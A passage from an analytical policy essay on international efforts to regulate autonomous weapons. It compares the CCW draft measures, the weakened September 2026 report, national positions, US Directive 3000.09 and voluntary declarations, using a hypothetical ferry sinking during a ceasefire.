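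The words "and/or" in measure D let armies comply in very different ways. One army could build a munition that obeys a stop order but has no timer, so it could still attack if an enemy jammed the order. Another could build one that nobody can recall but that eventually destroys itself, and measure D sets no deadline for that. One argument for the looser wording is that many naval mines have no receiver, so requiring a stop order would ban them. But most weapons that already have a radio could easily have a timer too, and for those the draft could have required both.

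A's navy could argue that its vehicle met all five measures. A was in the chain of command and assessed the targets. The patrol had a set area and a limit of three weeks. The vehicle never changed its mission, and operators could recall it twice a day until the antenna failed. The ferries were military objects while they carried troops. The best counterargument is that measure B requires A to adequately anticipate the effects of its order, and A couldn't do that for a three-week order against borrowed ships. The draft let each state decide what duration was too long.

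In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep every element of the draft and to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature". That restriction would have saved the ferry, because borrowed ferries would not qualify and A could not have loaded the sound of their engines. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Neither rule would have stopped the vehicle from sinking an enemy frigate during the ceasefire; only an expiry or a recall could have done so.

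The draft mentioned the chain of command again in its section on accountability, under which states "must" ensure that individuals can be held responsible for what happens. Stop Killer Robots told the experts in March that such chains "will and must always be human" (*Box V*, 2026). The draft didn't cover what should happen if the chain breaks after a weapon is launched. If the requirement to be "operated under" a chain of command applies throughout the operation, a weapon that keeps running after its government collapses breaches the measure, but there may be no one left to correct the breach.

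### Which weapons the rules would cover

The final report of September 2026 defines autonomous weapons by what they can do. Hours before the group adopted it, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said for the record that a system's purpose and primary function don't matter to the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, a drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails counts as an autonomous weapon even on flights when the link holds.

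Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, warns that the wording may be too broad. A networked sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to conduct a legal review of it.

The definition excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves chosen the specific target or group of targets. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 1 September, includes Norway's example of such a group, "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". The chair later confirmed that a category of targets doesn't qualify. The definition covers A's vehicle because A told it to look for ferries and left it to find one. It doesn't cover a drone that loses its link after the operator has picked out a truck, even though nobody can call the drone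 off.

Brazil wanted to narrow this exception. It feared that states would use it to exclude weapons because somebody had named a target, even if the operators knew nothing about the circumstances of the attack. Israel replied that people have made the critical judgement once they have chosen the target. That is true of a drone that strikes seconds later, but much less convincing for one that arrives after six hours, when a targeted truck may be carrying wounded soldiers. Brazil's version would have dealt better with that case.

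China said that since the First World War armies have used weapons that the victim sets off, and that nobody can choose in advance when those weapons will engage. If the exception required the planners to choose that moment as well as the target, the definition would cover many weapons that China considers non-autonomous.

### What happened to the five measures

By 1 September, Measure E was no longer in the text, but the other four measures were. Stop Killer Robots told the meeting that it regretted the loss of Measure E. Human Rights Watch's statement to the same meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to keep the other four.

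The chair proposed removing the limit on the number of engagements from measure B, because delegations disagreed on whether they needed it alongside a limit on scale. Turkey supported the removal, saying that nobody can sensibly fix the number in advance when many machines operate together. Stop Killer Robots answered that a weapon able to undertake unlimited engagements seemed "neither lawful or acceptable". Turkey has a point about swarms, but planners could set a total for the whole swarm. A cap on engagements is also one of the few limits that still works if a weapon's clock and position data are both wrong.

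Measure C caused a dispute that matters directly for weapons that lose contact with their operators. The draft barred a weapon from changing its parameters without a human "while active in an operational context". The chair wanted to delete those words so that the ban would always apply. Turkey wanted to keep them, arguing that systems under jamming or cyberattack must still be able to defend themselves, navigate and complete their missions. As an alternative, Turkey would let a person authorise either the change itself or the later use of the changed system.

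Turkey's alternative works when the weapon is in a workshop, where an engineer can examine what the software has learned before the next launch, but not when the weapon is in flight. If a munition changes its own target description while its communications are jammed, nobody can authorise its next attack, so under Turkey's wording it should hold fire. If Turkey means that the commander could approve such changes before launch, the rule would hardly restrict anything. Letting the weapon change its route but not its targets would meet most of Turkey's practical concern.

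The largest changes came on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number that many other countries had. The organisers had switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 later compared the published report with the June draft in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026).

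| Measure | What news reports indicate about the final report |
|---|---|
| **A. Chain of command** | The call for ethical considerations has gone, and so has a human review of targets that AI identifies. There is no report that the chain of command itself has gone. |
| **B. Limits** | The limit on the number of engagements has gone. There is no report that the limits on duration and area have. |
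| **C. Mission changes** | Gone, according to Hankyoreh 21. |
| **D. Deactivation** | There is no report of its removal. |
| **E. Place and targets** | Gone before the final week's debate on these measures. |

The evidence on measure C conflicts slightly. In the hours before adoption, Turkey stated that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised, so the text seems to have included some wording on parameters that evening. Delegations may have deleted it later that night, or a weaker version may remain. Hankyoreh 21 is the more reliable source on the outcome because it worked from the published report. Measure D probably survived, but the only evidence is that neither IANS nor Hankyoreh 21 lists it among the removals.

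The group also dropped a ban on using an autonomous weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Israel argued that the law requires commanders only to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information they have. The United States thought the clause duplicated another one. Austria found the objections hard to understand, because the clause restated existing law and had long been in the text without complaint. The clause was arguably the most useful sentence in the draft for weapons that nobody can supervise, because it would have made users responsible for establishing before launch, when someone is certain to be in charge, that the weapon's effects could be anticipated and limited.

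References to predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability were also removed. Russia, India and Israel had said that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear. The next day, a University of Nottingham representative offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them. Turkey objected that nobody can demand absolute predictability of a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Moon A-young of the Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who attended the talks, told Hankyoreh 21 that it will now be harder to trace what went wrong after an accident. The records matter most when no human was watching, because investigators may have no other account of what happened.

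Austria told a later meeting that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless concluded that the weakened report was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### "Human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement"

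Delegations argued at length about the order of these words. Pakistan had explained in 2025 that human judgement means applying the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions to an attack, and that human control means the ability to carry out those judgements by starting an attack, halting it, or changing its method or target. Supporters of "human judgement and control", including Portugal and Pakistan, feared that the other order would let a machine exercise the control.

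The United States wanted the text to include that possibility. It told the meeting that armies have built automated controls into weapons for decades, and that these put human judgements into effect. It is right about the engineering, since a timer that ends a munition's permission to attack at eight o'clock is an automated control, and may carry out the commander's decision more reliably than a radio order would. But a timer can't halt an attack if a school bus arrives, so it supplies only part of what Pakistan meant by control.

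The two sides are closer on the technology than their argument about word order suggests. Human Rights Watch (2025) had already agreed that absolute human control is not required, and the chair's text accepted that control can be direct or indirect. The United States mainly objects to making control a separate legal test. In May 2025 it called human control a new term that the law of armed conflict doesn't require and said that states interpret the term differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The United States would rather spell out the existing rules on attacks and list measures that help people follow them.

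### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Support for a treaty grew as the draft text got shorter. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft in September 2025, and more than 70 were a year later. JURIST reported that by the review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

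Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 changed over the week of the conference. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed the proposal, but by Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they haven't agreed on. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though hardly anyone seemed to know what the term meant. It then became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

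At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained the verb "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

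Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, thinks states that are serious about the problem will now have to go elsewhere. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, was defending its own compromise when it called the result a "significant step forward". The mandate keeps everyone in the talks for two more years, but it doesn't guarantee that the instrument will contain any prohibition, let alone an expiry rule. Any party can veto the instrument's content now and its legal status later.

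States dissatisfied with the CCW's Amended Protocol II negotiated a separate treaty outside the CCW in 1997 that bans anti-personnel mines. More than 150 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and five European countries that border Russia have since withdrawn. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly set clear limits for its members and some standard for other countries, while the countries with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

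### Why governments disagree

Russia holds that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that such weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm. It calls human control an important element of compliance but wants each state to choose the form. The United States also considers existing law sufficient and prefers voluntary norms. Turkey accepts human control as good policy but denies that it is an established legal requirement. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

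States that want a treaty reply that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria also fears a "myriad of national approaches". The ferry case gives these states a good argument. The sinking was illegal under existing law, but that could be established only after it had happened, and convicting anyone would have been difficult. A binding limit on duration could have put A in breach on the Sunday, before anyone died. The Americans could fairly reply that the duty to take feasible precautions already required a shorter patrol, but a limit set in hours would prevent arguments over what was feasible.

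The UN and the ICRC renewed their joint appeal for bans and restrictions in August 2026, warning that "the risks have intensified", according to the Associated Press' *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). They did not ask for a blanket ban. After the November conference, the ICRC said it regretted that the parties had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

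China's position is harder to classify. It supports developing rules within the CCW by consensus. In 2018 it submitted a paper listing five features of the weapons it would regulate, one of which was "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started. The others were lethality, the absence of human control throughout the task, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond what people expect. A weapon needed all five to qualify, so almost any real weapon would be exempt, including any with an off switch.

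In a 2022 paper, China added a category of acceptable weapons, which people can suspend at any time. On a strict reading, a munition that an enemy has jammed fits neither this category nor the unacceptable one, because nobody can suspend it while it is jammed, but it has an off switch that worked at launch. The two categories therefore leave out the weapons that raise the question of what happens after command ends.

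France puts the most emphasis on the chain of command. In 2022 it joined Germany and five other European countries in proposing to outlaw autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. A year earlier, the French defence ministry's ethics committee had argued against weapons that can rewrite their own rules of operation, partly because they would break that chain. These positions clearly oppose weapons that change their own missions or operate without a chain of command. They are less clear about a weapon that is launched under a chain of command and keeps running after that chain has gone. The phrase "completely outside" suggests that a lawful launch might be enough to exempt such a weapon from the ban.

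### The Pentagon's directive

The US directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in 2023. It requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include human-supervised defences that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden attack.

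Besides its clause on breaking off an engagement, the directive has a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. These weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. If communications degrade or fail, they must not select and engage new targets by themselves, but they may still finish an attack on a target that an authorised person chose earlier.

The Pentagon's rule on lost contact is the most direct of any in the policies compared here. It is a good rule because it stops jamming from turning a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. But it has a large gap, because a weapon that the Pentagon has approved as autonomous may keep choosing targets after its link fails, provided it stays within its limits. How long it may do so depends on the commander's settings and the officials who reviewed the design.

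The rule may soon change. Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a national security memorandum in June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in September, and the government had published no new version by late that month.

Tan also notes that the 2023 directive contains provisions similar to those that disappeared in Geneva. This fits the American argument that such measures make good policy but should not become law. The weakness of relying on policy is that the government that adopted the lost-communications rule can drop it without anyone else's consent.

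### Voluntary and allied commitments

The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than fifty countries have endorsed it. They agree that armed forces should use AI within a responsible human chain of command and control, and that states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. NATO's 2021 principle of "governability" uses nearly the same words about deactivation.

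Both texts provide for deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways. A's vehicle behaved exactly as A intended, so neither commitment clearly called for stopping it. Both commitments also depend on someone being able to reach the system. A more useful version would cover expired orders as well as malfunctions, and would specify what the system should do if the deactivation signal can't reach it.

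Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rules out weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. It doesn't require real-time supervision, because a ship may have to fire at a hypersonic missile faster than any person could react. That is sensible for a ship with a crew. But the required involvement can include design, testing and setting limits, so the policy would probably let a British commander launch a weapon that nobody can recall, if the preparation was good enough.

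Voluntary commitments may also be losing support. At a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a plan. At the next summit, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the follow-up, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

Think tanks and scholars helped prepare these policies. In 2021 Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, wrote principles for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His principles placed the use of such weapons under a responsible human chain of command. The 2023 directive and the Political Declaration have since addressed many of the same points. More recent scholars concentrate on what the official texts leave vague. For example, Oktenli's rules for withdrawing permissions would supply the missing instruction for an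 autonomous weapon that is out of contact.

| Proposal | Must someone be able to stop it? | Limits on time and area? | May it change its own mission? | Human chain of command? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CCW draft, December 2025** | Yes, or it must disable itself | Yes, but no figures | Not significantly, without a human | Yes |
| **Directive 3000.09 (2023)** | It must break off or ask an operator if it can't keep to its limits | Yes, to match the commander's intentions | Changes to the system call for new testing | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise judgement |
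| **Political Declaration** | Yes, if it behaves in unintended ways | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |
| **NATO governability** | Yes, if it behaves in unintended ways | Not mentioned | It must keep to its intended functions | Appropriate human-machine interaction |
| **British policy (2022)** | Not always in real time | Depends on the context | Depends on the context | Human involvement throughout the life cycle |
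| **China's acceptable weapons (2022)** | Yes, at any time | Not mentioned | Unexpected growth in functions is a mark of unacceptable weapons | Always under human control |
| **Oktenli** | It must lose permission to attack when evidence fails | Yes, stated before launch | It may lose permissions quickly but regain them only slowly | People hold all legal authority |

None of the official texts says that a weapon's permission to attack must end when nobody has renewed it.

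### Who is bound, and what anyone could check

The Political Declaration, NATO's principles and the September report create no legal duties, and Turkey recorded its own understanding of this before the report was adopted. Directive 3000.09 binds American personnel, and British policy guides Britain's armed forces, but another country can't sue over a breach of either. The ICRC's proposals bind nobody until states adopt them. Only the older rules legally bind countries. The law on attacks applies to every weapon, and the treaties on mines apply to the countries that joined them.

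The mine treaties also show how hard it is to check compliance. Suppose inspectors want to be 95% confident that no more than 1 mine in 1,000 still works after its backup should have disabled it. Even if every mine in the sample passes, they need to test *n* mines, where

0.999^n = 0.05

That gives about 3,000 mines. An army could afford to destroy that many cheap mines in tests, but hardly that many munitions that each cost as much as a car. It could test the fuse circuits without destroying the weapons, though the results would be weaker evidence of how the weapons perform after a hard landing.

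A software limit is easy to demonstrate and to undo. Inspectors could load an eight o'clock deadline into an unarmed munition, cut its link and check that its permission expires on time, but the owner could install a different version the next day. To rule that out, inspectors would need access to the code and a way to confirm that every weapon runs it. Turkey said in its statement of 4 September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, and other arms producers are unlikely to be more willing to share them. A hardware limit is a better candidate because a separate timer circuit is harder to change across a whole fleet than a line of code.

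Outsiders can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose the target of a drone strike. Investigators would need the launch order, the settings and the weapon's own records, and the side that fired it would hold most of these. A duty to preserve such records would help a court martial, a claims commission or a later government establish how long a weapon had permission to attack and who gave it, though it wouldn't reveal a violation to an enemy during a war. The traceability language that the experts deleted in September was the part of the draft closest to such a duty.

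Any army can name the officer in charge on the day of launch, so a claim that a chain of command exists is easy to make and hard to disprove. Checking that the chain lasted as long as the weapon kept operating would require further records, such as handover notes like the ones commander B received, signed renewals, and a list of every system still running when a ceasefire begins. Two sides that wanted a ceasefire to hold could exchange such lists without waiting for the outcome of the talks in Geneva, just as Amended Protocol II already requires them to hand over maps of their minefields.
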